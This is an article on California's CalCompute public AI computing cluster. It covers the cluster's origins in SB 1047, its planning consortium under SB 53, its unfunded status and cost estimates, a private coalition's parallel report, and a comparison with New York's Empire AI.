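# CalCompute: California's planned public computing cluster for AI

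## The first proposal: CalCompute in the vetoed bill SB 1047

CalCompute is a cluster of computers for artificial intelligence (AI) that California intends to own and share with researchers and others who lack such machines. As of early December 2026, nobody has built it. The law that provides for it, SB 53 of September 2025, requires a 14-member consortium to plan it and report by 1 January 2027, but even the planning depends on funding that the Legislature has not provided. CalCompute was first proposed in February 2024 in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

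Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs (graphics processing units), specialised chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. To train a large model, a developer links thousands of GPUs with fast networking so that the chips work together on one job. A cloud computing cluster is a set of linked machines that people use over a network. Users pay for time on the cluster or are given it, instead of owning the machines. People often measure a cluster by how many GPUs it has.

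Private companies run most such clusters. CalCompute would be a public option, meaning a service that government offers alongside private ones and that nobody has to use. To build it, the state would need an appropriation, which is a legislative act that authorises spending for a stated purpose. A California statute can describe a programme in detail without funding it, but the Legislature must then appropriate the money separately.

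Neither the first nor the last version of SB 1047 set a size for CalCompute, but the bill's safety rules for private companies give a sense of scale. They applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication) and cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. The rules defined a "computing cluster" as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or just under twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so it would take longer in practice.

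### A safety bill with a cluster attached

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required developers of the largest models to put cybersecurity protections in place before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. From 2026 they would have needed an outside audit every year. The state attorney general could have sued, and where a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, a first penalty could have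 reached 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, or about $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered.

The case for adding a public cluster concerned who gets to take part in AI research. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing that April, treats CalCompute as a response to market dynamics. The committee worried that universities and public-minded bodies were losing their place in the field to a few companies, and it cited a Washington Post report that Meta wanted 350,000 GPUs while Stanford's language-processing group had 68. The same part of the analysis discusses rules, also in the bill at that stage, that would have made cloud companies publish uniform prices. Wiener said in a February press release from Economic Security California Action (2024) that the cluster would let "startups, researchers,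 and community groups" join in developing large AI systems.

Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three co-sponsors along with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, cared a good deal about the cluster. When the Senate first passed the bill in May, the statement from Economic Security California Action (2024) had a subtitle about CalCompute rather than catastrophic risk. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill and called its safety rules "speculative fiction", also commended the inclusion of CalCompute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

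### Two versions of CalCompute

The cluster that Wiener proposed in February is not quite the one that the Legislature approved in August. The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), differs from the final text on most of the points that matter:

| | As introduced, 7 February 2024 | As passed, 28–29 August 2024 |
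|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Department of Technology, through consultants | A 14-member consortium in the Government Operations Agency (GovOps) |
| Task | Create the cluster | Develop a framework for creating the cluster |
| Purpose | Primarily research into the safe deployment of large AI models, with equitable innovation | Safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable AI, through research of public benefit and wider access to compute |
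| Home of the cluster | Not specified | The University of California (UC), as far as possible |
| Reports to the Legislature | Every year | Once, by 1 January 2026 |
| Private donations | The department may accept them | UC may accept them if it hosts the cluster |
| Condition | An appropriation in a budget act | An appropriation in a budget act |

The August text gave safety research less prominence than the February text, which had listed it first in the cluster's "primary focus". In August, "safe" was one of four adjectives describing the AI that the cluster should advance, and the framework had to achieve, at a minimum, research that benefits the public and wider access to computing resources. A project on crop disease would clearly fit the August purpose, but under the February text it would have had to qualify as "equitable innovation". The August text also dropped two of the February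 text's safety-related tasks: a process for weighing the downstream harms of what users did with the cluster, and a survey of the computing the state could use in a security, health or natural disaster emergency.

The change in wording had limited significance, because both versions left the choice of projects to a later plan and neither would have settled how much safety research the cluster did. Wiener does not seem to have thought the purpose had changed. In a 2025 statement on SB 53, whose purpose clause follows the August wording, he still described a cluster for research into the safe and secure deployment of large-scale models.

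The August version moved responsibility up from the Department of Technology to GovOps, the agency that contains it, and also changed who would take part. The February consultants were to include people from national laboratories, public universities, professional associations and the private sector. The August consortium would have drawn its members from academics, labour organisations, ethicists and consumer advocates, technical experts and agency staff. The head of GovOps would have picked eight members, and the leaders of the two legislative chambers three each. The new list added unions and dropped the private sector as a separate category, although a company's engineer could presumably still have qualified as a technical expert.

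The largest difference is in how much the state promised. The February text required a cluster to be created, after the consultants had written a plan covering seven topics, from the pricing of existing cloud providers to the retention of technologists in public jobs. Under the August text, the duty ended with the consortium's report. If the consortium had delivered it on time, the Legislature could have done nothing further without anyone breaking the law.

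The August text dealt much more fully with the practical questions on which construction would depend. The consortium had to estimate the cost to the state of building and maintaining CalCompute, suggest possible sources of funding, recommend who should govern it, and describe in detail any proposed contracts with companies. It also had a deadline, which the February consultants did not. Given how little anyone knew about the project at that point, it may have been more sensible to legislate for a plan than for a cluster. But a plan was a smaller commitment, and supporters who kept saying that SB 1047 "would establish" a public cluster were describing something closer to the earlier version. They also left out that even the earlier version depended on a later budget.

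### Why the text changed, and what the cluster would cost

The committee analyses only partly explain the change. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), written for a hearing on 18 June 2024, lists several commitments Wiener had made about future amendments. One was to place CalCompute in the state's university system instead of the Department of Technology. The committee gave no reason for this. It also wanted to move a different body, the proposed regulator of AI developers, out of the same department and under a new board, for the sake of transparency, accountability and public participation. The same reasons may have applied to CalCompute, but the committee did not say so.

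The consortium came later still. In a version of the California Legislature's *Bill Text* that appears to follow the June hearing, the Department of Technology still commissions consultants to create the cluster. The bill therefore changed to a planning body between then and the final votes at the end of August, while Wiener was reworking much of the rest of it in response to industry criticism.

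In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had urged Wiener to add transparency and accountability measures so that industry could not co-opt the cluster. The committee also relayed a warning from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill. The institute argued that if CalCompute relied on private donations, the money would probably come from the companies the bill was meant to regulate, which would gain influence over the project and perhaps over later regulation. It asked for limits on donors and a stated preference for public money. The August text partly addressed the committee's concern by including union and consumer representatives in the consortium and requiring disclosure of proposed deals with companies. It largely left the institute's concern unaddressed, because it let UC take private donations for CalCompute without limiting who could give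 or what they could ask for in return.

Neither version of the bill stated what the cluster would cost. Under "fiscal effect", the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted only that the bill was "keyed fiscal", the Legislature's label for a bill that an appropriations committee must examine. The August text left the question of cost to the consortium, which suggests that the drafters had no number they trusted. A year later, in a fiscal analysis of SB 53, staff of the California Legislature still described the possible cost to UC of operating CalCompute as "unknown but potentially significant".

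### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 30 to 9. Support had fallen, but the public argument over the summer was about the duties on developers, and there is little sign that the cluster lost the bill any votes.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it would have imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large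 system. He accepted that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not, but he wanted regulation based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do.

Newsom's veto message does not mention CalCompute. He summarised the bill as a set of safeguards for developers and for the companies that sell them computing power, plus a new state board. He could not have kept the cluster while vetoing the rest of the bill, because a California governor can strike individual items only from measures that appropriate money, and SB 1047 appropriated none. The message does not show whether he approved of the cluster.

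### The governor's working group

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise on how the state should regulate the most advanced systems. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, but she might have seemed a natural ally for a public cluster because she said in a Washington Post report that the public sector lags far behind industry in resources and talent. The Senate committee used that report to explain CalCompute.

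The group published its final report in June 2025, and SB 53 drew on it, though it is unclear how much the CalCompute provisions did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, quotes the working group at length on which developers a law should cover, transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It does not quote the report on CalCompute. It introduces the consortium as something SB 53 shares with SB 1047, and justifies the cluster by the universities' shortage of compute.

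The committee relied on the working group's report for nearly everything else, so it would probably have mentioned a recommendation for a public cluster if the report had made one. The committee's silence does not rule out a favourable remark about public compute somewhere in the report. But the traceable origin of CalCompute is Wiener's 2024 bill, and anyone who says the working group recommended the cluster should be able to cite the passage.

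## What SB 53 establishes: the consortium, its mandate and its report

Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, a little over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The early text in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, provides only for a consortium to plan CalCompute and protections for employees of the largest AI developers who report serious dangers. Wiener had not yet included the safety duties that caused most of the argument in 2024.

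### From a CalCompute bill to a transparency law

Through the spring the bill's title was "CalCompute: foundation models: whistleblowers". (A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model trained on a broad range of data.) Its sponsors were the Secure AI Project and two groups that had co-sponsored SB 1047, Economic Security California Action and Encode. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 8 April, no one had submitted written opposition in time for the hearing. The committee approved it 13–0 and recommended it for the consent calendar, which is for uncontested measures. The full Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *CA SB53* (2025).

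On July 8, Wiener added rules to the bill that drew on the report of the governor's working group and would require the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents for a hearing the following week. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed the bill unless it was amended.

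None of the objections on record concerned CalCompute. In a joint September letter, quoted at length by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They said developers should not be held responsible for models that outsiders had modified, and they feared that the quarterly risk summaries companies would send to the state could leak. They also thought existing whistleblower law was enough and a fine of up to $1 million was too high for a paperwork error. Amendments over the summer had already dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million, but none of the concessions the committee listed involved CalCompute.

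Those amendments were large enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to the committee, its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained in a hearing transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The committee approved it 12 to 1 on 11 September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 the next day. (The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives 45 to 7, but its staff wrote it before the roll call was available.) The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to the California Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

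Eight senators voted against the bill in September, though none had opposed it in May. The CalCompute provisions had barely changed in between, which suggests that the eight objected to the rules for developers. By September the bill's title was "Artificial intelligence models: large developers" and no longer mentioned CalCompute.

UC, the cluster's likely host, supported the bill, as did the California Federation of Labor Unions and the service workers' union SEIU California. The lack of opposition to the cluster also meant that it received little scrutiny. About one page of the Assembly committee's 29-page September analysis discusses CalCompute.

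### What the cluster must be

The CalCompute provisions are all in section 11546.8 of California's Government Code, which Counsel Stack, a legal research service, reproduces. Subdivision (a) places the consortium in GovOps and gives it the single task of writing a framework, or plan, for the cluster. The consortium has no power to buy machines, hire staff to run them or admit users.

The purposes are the same as in SB 1047's final text. CalCompute is meant to support research that benefits the public and widen access to computing, to advance AI that is safe, ethical, equitable and sustainable. The section defines none of these words, and they could describe quite different machines. In April and September, Wiener described a cluster for safety research, but in July Wiener described one that would give startups and researchers the resources to develop large-scale systems themselves. Studying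 or testing an existing model often takes far fewer GPUs than training a large new one. The consortium could satisfy the law with a plan for either kind of cluster, and its choice would largely determine how big CalCompute had to be.

Subdivision (c) requires the consortium to make "reasonable efforts" to have CalCompute established within UC "to the extent possible". This requirement binds only the consortium, so UC has no duty under the section to accept the cluster. If UC refused, or asked for terms that the state would not meet, the consortium could propose another host as long as it had made a real attempt. The section also does not specify whether "within the University of California" means one campus, several, or the university's central administration.

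Only subdivision (d) describes the cluster itself. CalCompute must include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", staff to operate and maintain it, and staff to train and support its users.

The words "fully owned and hosted" appear to rule out a programme that relies mainly on rented commercial cloud. The section does not name the owner, but on the natural reading a public body would own and run the computers. UC could meet this requirement by buying GPU servers and installing them on a campus. Giving researchers credits to spend with Amazon or Google would not be enough, and leasing machines that a company still owned probably would not be either. It is unclear whether UC would be "hosting" a cluster that it owned but kept in a commercial data centre, where a company supplied the building, power and cooling, because the drafters did not define the term.

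Under the same subdivision, CalCompute is "not limited to" the listed items, so the consortium could propose a publicly owned core with some rented capacity, such as commercial cloud for busy periods. It would have to describe any contract for rented capacity in its report and show that the contract was compatible with public ownership and the preference for UC.

The staffing requirements may be hard to meet. Researchers who have never used a large cluster need help to divide a job among many GPUs and to recover when some of them fail, and people who can provide that help are in demand elsewhere. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a Washington Post report that nearly 70 percent of people with AI doctorates go into private industry, up from 21 percent two decades earlier. The section requires this expertise but does not address what the state or UC could pay for it.

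### Fourteen unpaid members

Subdivision (g) divides the consortium's seats among four groups:

| Seats | Group | Who appoints |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | UC, other public and private research institutions, and national laboratories | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of Government Operations |
| 3 | Labour organisations whose workers are affected | Speaker of the Assembly |
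| 3 | Ethicists, consumer advocates and other public interest groups | Senate Rules Committee |

The Secretary of Government Operations, who heads GovOps and belongs to the governor's cabinet, appoints eight of the consortium's 14 members. The section does not specify a chair, quorum or voting rule. If the consortium decided by simple majority, the secretary's appointees could adopt a framework over the objections of every labour and public interest member. They would have reason to avoid that, because the Legislature would have to pay for the cluster, and its leaders might not back a plan that their own appointees had opposed.

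In the March text the secretary also chose eight members. Members were to come from five groups, the fifth being staff of other state departments, but the text set no number of seats for any group. The President pro Tempore of the Senate and the Speaker each chose three people from any of the groups. The unions might therefore have had one seat or six. The July text gave each group a fixed number of seats, removed the state staff, and moved the Senate's three appointments from the President pro Tempore to the Senate Rules Committee. The last change is smaller than it looks, since the President pro Tempore chairs that committee.

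The consortium's fixed seats guarantee places for unions and public interest groups but not for startups, which the bill's supporters regularly name among the cluster's future users. A startup founder could join only as a technical expert, a route also open to an engineer from a company hoping to sell equipment to CalCompute. UC representatives may help write the plan for a cluster that the law prefers to place at UC. The consortium could hardly judge what UC can manage without asking it, but the other members will need to treat its estimates with some care.

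Members receive no pay, only reimbursement for necessary expenses. This probably favours people whose employers will let them do the work on salary, such as professors and union officials. It also means staff or contractors will likely do much of the research and drafting. The AGORA text has no rule on pay or on how the consortium ends. Wiener added both later in March. Under the final law, the consortium dissolves when GovOps submits the report to the Legislature.

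The consortium ends when it submits its report, not on the deadline of 1 January 2027, so missing the deadline would not by itself end it. But after the report is submitted, no body will have a duty to answer legislators' questions, revise the costs when chip prices change, or begin construction. If the Legislature wanted any of that done, it would have to assign the work to someone else.

### The framework report

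Subdivision (f) requires the report to contain seven things:

1. A survey of the cloud computing that public bodies, companies and nonprofits already operate in California.
2. An analysis of what CalCompute would cost the state to build and maintain, with possible sources of money.
3. Recommendations on who should govern the cluster and how it should run over time.
4. Recommendations on its use, including a process for choosing users and projects.
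5. An analysis of the state's technology workforce, with fair ways to strengthen it and a role for CalCompute in doing so.
6. A detailed account of any proposed partnership, contract or licence with a company or other non-government body.
7. Recommendations on how to give priority to existing public sector workers when creating and managing the cluster.

The March text already contained all seven, along with the two purposes, the preference for UC and the required components. The Legislature later changed who would do the planning but not the work assigned to them.

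Two of the seven items concern workers, the same number as concern the cluster's governance and use. Subdivision (e) adds that the consortium must follow labour law. This emphasis is consistent with the unions' three seats and their support for the bill. It could also affect the design. If the plan gave priority to current public employees, the consortium might prefer a site where UC or a state department already has computing staff, and it would have a reason not to hire a company to run daily operations.

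The CalCompute section of SB 53 leaves almost every technical decision to the consortium. It sets no number of GPUs or minimum computing capacity. It does not identify the users, beyond the general aim of wider access, or settle whether they would pay the full cost, a subsidised price or nothing. It also does not mention electricity or water, although AI data centres need a great deal of power and "sustainable" is one of the section's four aims.

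SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they protect the weights of their unreleased models. Weights are the numbers set during training, and a thief would need them to copy a model. More surprisingly, the CalCompute section has no similar rule, although many unrelated groups might train models on the public cluster. The consortium could address security under governance and operation, and a competent one surely would, but the law does not require it to.

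The consortium also has little room to conclude that California should not build the cluster, because it must deliver a framework "for the creation and operation of CalCompute". It does not have to compare CalCompute with cheaper or quicker ways to widen access, such as buying commercial cloud time for universities. A sceptical legislator would have to make that comparison without the consortium's help, though the survey of existing computing and the cost analysis would provide some of the material.

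### Whether the law "creates" CalCompute

SB 53 appropriated no money for CalCompute. The official summary in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) ends with the entry "Appropriation: NO". Yet people often say that the law created CalCompute, and some of the most prominent statements on the day Newsom signed it encouraged that idea. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), a press release from a group affiliated with one of the bill's sponsors, describes "legislation that creates CalCompute" and that "establishes a public option for cloud computing". In the same release, Teri Olle, who directs the group's work in California, called the law "an investment in the computing power" for future innovation.

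The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) makes a different mistake. It correctly describes a consortium that would develop a framework for a public cluster, but then refers to "The consortium, called CalCompute", although the law reserves that name for the cluster. Readers could mistake later news of the consortium, such as its first appointments, for news that CalCompute was running.

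Legislative staff were sometimes imprecise too. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a consortium "to create a public computing cluster" in the opening summary of its September analysis, though it described the task correctly further on. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses mentioned "a public cloud cluster within GovOps", but the law places the consortium in GovOps, while the cluster would preferably go to UC. The Secure AI Project and its allies came closer in their letter of support, writing that the bill would "set in motion CalCompute". The most accurate short description, though clumsy, is in a summary for the Assembly floor vote, which describes the bill as providing, "upon appropriation, for the creation of a framework to create" a cluster.

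It is fair in a weak sense to say that SB 53 "creates" CalCompute. The law gave the project a name, some purposes and a list of required parts, so a future Legislature that wanted a public cluster would have a starting point. But the section doesn't require anyone to build it, and the Legislature would have to fund the planning and then separately provide far more money for the cluster.

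## The missing appropriation: cost, budget and the January 2027 deadline

The CalCompute section has been part of the Government Code since SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but under subdivision (k) it becomes operative only when the Legislature appropriates money for its purposes. Until then, the section is in effect, but no one is required to carry out its duties.

The condition covers the planning as well as the cluster. Without an appropriation, nobody has to appoint the consortium's members and GovOps does not have to send the Legislature a report, so missing the 1 January 2027 deadline would not break the law. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in the state's register of reports owed to the Legislature, can give a different impression because it lists the due date without mentioning the condition. Its filing date was still blank in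 August 2026.

Funding is now very unlikely to arrive before the deadline. The 2025–26 legislative session ended on 30 November, and the new Legislature will not take up ordinary business until January. If it funds the section then, the duties will take effect after their deadline has passed. The consortium could presumably still meet and report late, but legislators would probably set a new date. They could do that in a budget trailer bill, which changes other laws to fit the budget.

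Subdivision (k) sets no minimum appropriation, so one that covered only the consortium's work would probably make the whole section operative, including the rules on what the cluster must contain. GovOps probably could not trigger the section by paying for a plan out of its ordinary budget, because the appropriation has to be for the section's purposes.

### What the estimates cover

The only official cost estimates come from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, whose staff analysed SB 53 for a hearing on 20 August 2025. GovOps told them planning would cost $2.5 million in total, for expert contractors, infrastructure planning, and staff to manage the project, do the research and write the report. GovOps could not break the figure down. It expected to rely on contract workers because the bill allowed so little time.

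The committee estimated a wider range, from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, which suggests that staff thought the work might cost much less than GovOps had said. Staff also included the unpaid members' expenses, which GovOps had left out, and put them at no more than the low tens of thousands of dollars.

The $2.5 million is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. For the same analysis, the state's Department of Justice estimated that its own duties under the bill would cost $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, and it tied those sums to eight staff positions and outside consultants. GovOps gave no such detail. Its figure also assumed a deadline that the state is about to miss. With more time, the agency might use permanent staff instead of contractors, or it might pay people for longer.

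There is no cost figure for the cluster itself. The committee listed an "unknown but potentially significant" cost pressure for UC, a term California's fiscal analyses use for a demand for spending that a bill makes likely but does not require. That amount covers only operating CalCompute. The analysis has no separate estimate for buying the GPUs or preparing a building to house them.

As a matter of law, the CalCompute section added nothing to the state's costs, because every duty in it depends on a later vote to fund it. That may have made the section easier to pass, but it also makes the votes for SB 53 weak evidence that legislators want to pay for a public cluster. A member could consistently support the bill and oppose every later request for funds.

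The committee noted that private donations might offset some of UC's costs. SB 53 lets UC accept them if it hosts the cluster, as SB 1047 would have. But donations cannot replace the appropriation, because subdivision (k) also applies to the donation clause and only the Legislature can make an appropriation. Even a gift covering the full price of the cluster would not create the consortium. UC already raises private money for many purposes and could presumably accept a gift of GPUs now, but the resulting cluster would not legally be CalCompute.

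### The 2026–27 budget

California's budget year begins on 1 July. The governor proposes a budget in January and revises it in May, the Legislature must pass one by 15 June, and the two sides often amend it later in the summer. Newsom signed SB 53 three months into the 2025–26 budget year, so the 2026–27 budget was the project's first regular chance of funding. In March 2026 a status table from the UC CalCompute Coalition, a private group that campaigns for the cluster, still listed the appropriation and the appointments as pending.

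It was a bad year to ask for money, because Newsom's January proposal planned to cut the state government's running costs by up to 7.95 percent, or about $1.56 billion in 2026–27. The new responsibility it proposed for GovOps was the California Education Learning Lab, a grant programme for college teaching that would move there from another office. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 23 April listed the Learning Lab first among the GovOps items, as did Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5's *Agenda* (2026) for 28 April.

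In StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026), the coalition's director, Daniel Romo, says CalCompute was left out of the budget during a review in May. Officials may have turned down a request for money, or nobody may have made a formal one.

Newsom and legislative leaders announced their final budget agreement on 26 June. Two months later, the Legislative Analyst's Office, the Legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, listed the agreement's optional spending in *General Fund Discretionary Spending in the 2026‑27 Spending Plan* (2026). Its tables add up to about $5.7 billion from the General Fund, the state's main account. CalCompute does not appear under either GovOps or UC. The GovOps items are $4 million for the Learning Lab, $3.6 million for an Office of Civil Rights and two smaller amounts. UC has 25 lines worth about $152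 million, including $14.9 million for its science and innovation institutes and $5.3 million for stadium lighting at Berkeley.

Sixteen of those 25 UC lines are larger than the $2.5 million GovOps wanted for planning, so the state could evidently have afforded the plan. The request may have gone unfunded because no legislator with influence over the budget made it a priority, or because the administration was reluctant to pay for a plan that would end in a request for far more.

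The Legislature had a later opportunity to fund CalCompute when it passed AB 113, a bill amending the budget, on 1 September. The bill, the California Legislature's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), provides $17 million under one GovOps item and divides all of it among named programmes and community organisations. The largest share, $6 million, goes to a foundation in the Inland Empire, east of Los Angeles. None of the $17 million is for CalCompute, and the bill does not change GovOps's main operating item. It does amend several UC items, but money to start a consortium inside GovOps would more naturally go to GovOps.

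The same budget did fund other technology. AB 113 sets aside $30 million for the governor's economic development office to strengthen California's position in quantum technologies and deep space research. StateScoop also reported $560,000 to help procurement staff with generative AI purchases and modernisation. In June, Newsom announced a contract with Anthropic that gives state agencies its Claude assistant at half price. So far, California has widened its own access to AI by buying from private companies, which is much quicker than building a cluster.

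As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of an appropriation for CalCompute or of any appointment to the consortium. On 1 December, Romo was still citing the lack of budget money as the reason a private group had taken up the work.

### The UC CalCompute Coalition

In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition was campaigning for an appropriation and inviting people to apply for nomination to all 14 seats, although it has no power to fill any of them. The coalition describes itself as independent and community-led, despite the "UC" in its name. Its partners include the Economic Security Project and Encode, which both have ties to the 2024 and 2025 bills.

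After the budget left CalCompute out, the coalition formed a consortium itself. Romo told StateScoop that the coalition's members had the connections to do so and that GovOps "gave us their blessing". The group, which the article calls the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, includes researchers from seven California universities, among them Stanford and the University of Southern California, as well as people from Empire AI, New York's public computing project. It plans to publish a report by 1 January.

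On Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, the coalition calls itself simply CalCompute, which makes it easy to confuse with the state's planned cluster. It says there that it is not a government agency, but it also refers to the report that SB 53 calls for as "our report" and claims a mandate to write it. It asked donors for about $13,700, of which $3,700 would pay for language models to help with research and drafting. The other $10,000 would rent computing power for tests of AI models and for researchers who lack their own.

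The coalition planned to work in phases, finishing a survey of existing computing and an analysis of costs and funding in September, governance and rules of use in October, and workforce and partnerships in December. These cover the subjects that SB 53 sets for the framework report. The coalition also asks at what level of use owning machines would become cheaper than renting them, which goes beyond what the law asks for. Legislators would need the answer to judge whether the law's requirement of an owned platform makes financial sense.

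Even a very good answer would not make this the framework report, which has to come from the official consortium. GovOps's approval cannot replace an appropriation. It also cannot replace the appointments, because the agency cannot fill six of the 14 seats. If the Legislature funds the section later, the official consortium will still have to be appointed and write its own plan, though it could borrow from the coalition's work.

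The coalition's report comes from people who want the cluster built and may hope to run it. The Manifund page includes questions about what "we" will look like as an entity, how that entity will relate to UC, and how it will pay for maintenance once it has received resources. The report's survey of who has computing power and who lacks it could still be valuable, but the cost estimates will need an outside check. The $13,700 budget also gives some reason for caution, since it is less than one percent of what GovOps expected to spend, although the coalition's members presumably give much of their time for free.

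StateScoop's article already describes the project as an effort led by CalCompute, "the state's initiative". A headline in January saying that CalCompute has delivered its report could easily mislead readers into thinking that the state has met its deadline.

### A surcharge and a new governor

In September 2026 Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and in its report, dated 16 November, GovOps itself recommended establishing CalCompute as a publicly owned and operated resource. According to StateScoop, its purpose would be to let independent researchers test advanced AI systems, evaluate safety measures and look for security risks. That is closer to the safety cluster Wiener described in 2024 than to a general resource for startups and universities. Romo welcomed the recommendation but called safety oversight "such a small aspect" of what the coalition wants.

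GovOps also proposed raising money for CalCompute through a percentage surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. These are private bodies that assess the safety of AI systems under SB 813, another recently signed law. The surcharge would raise money from the industry without giving any company the influence that a large donor might expect, which was the Future of Life Institute's concern about donations in 2024.

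How much the surcharge would raise depends on its rate and on how much developers spend on verification. At an illustrative rate of 5 percent, they would have to spend $50 million to cover GovOps's $2.5 million for planning, and $2 billion to cover every $100 million of equipment. The verification market is only beginning, and its growth would depend heavily on whether the Legislature makes independent testing compulsory, as the same report recommends. The surcharge might also legally count as a tax, which would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. It looks adequate to fund a plan but doubtful as the main funding for a large cluster, at least in its early years.

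It is also unclear how hard the administration will push for CalCompute. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor's press release for the report, opens with proposals for compulsory safety standards, outside testing, emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI that designs its own successors, but does not include CalCompute among these headline proposals.

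Newsom will leave office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on AI legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The pledge concerned the safety recommendations as a whole and did not promise funding for a cluster. Becerra's first budget is due by 10 January, within days of taking office, so officials will have prepared most of it under Newsom. The May revision could be a better guide to what Becerra wants.

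The state's finances leave room for the planning money. According to *FYI*, a summary of the budget plan (Sisney 2026), the June agreement balances the General Fund in 2026–27 and 2027–28. It reduces but does not eliminate the deficits expected after that. Construction would be harder to fund because the spending would probably fall in those later years. If the Legislature appropriated money in June 2027 and gave the consortium about a year, as SB 53 originally did, the framework report would come in mid-2028, and construction money would be very unlikely before the 2028–29 budget.

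CalCompute may also need a new champion in the Legislature, because Wiener announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress. Meanwhile, Echelman (2026), in *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers*, reported in November that UC and the community colleges were discussing expanding their own alternatives to commercial AI while continuing to work with private providers. If UC goes ahead, it will have more of the staff and experience that a host for CalCompute needs, but it may also have less reason to accept a state cluster that comes with conditions.

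## What existing public clusters show about the case for CalCompute

Supporters' case for CalCompute begins with a shortage of computing power for academic researchers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee contrasted the Stanford group's 68 GPUs with Meta's planned 350,000. It also noted that companies produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academics produced three, although universities had led the field until 2014. The GPU counts date from early 2024, and both universities and companies have bought many newer chips since. But in August 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computing research, still called access to AI infrastructure "highly uneven".

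A second argument concerns market power. Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, wrote in a CalMatters piece, *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate computing power and that smaller firms cannot afford enough of it. Economic Security California Action predicted in a 2025 press release, *California Assembly Passes SB 53*, that CalCompute would "disrupt" the three companies' dominance.

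Supporters disagree somewhat about who would benefit. An August 2025 letter from the sponsors of SB 53 and their allies described a cluster for academics and startups. Wiener and later GovOps presented safety research as the cluster's purpose, but the letter did not, although its signatories included AI safety researchers such as Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

### Empire AI in New York

The letter's signatories compared CalCompute to Empire AI, a computing project shared by New York universities. Both ideas date from early 2024, but New York funded its project almost at once. The state's budget that spring included $275 million for it, according to *New York launches Empire AI consortium* (2024). The first cluster, Alpha, opened in October 2024 with the help of a donation from the Simons Foundation and space in an existing building.

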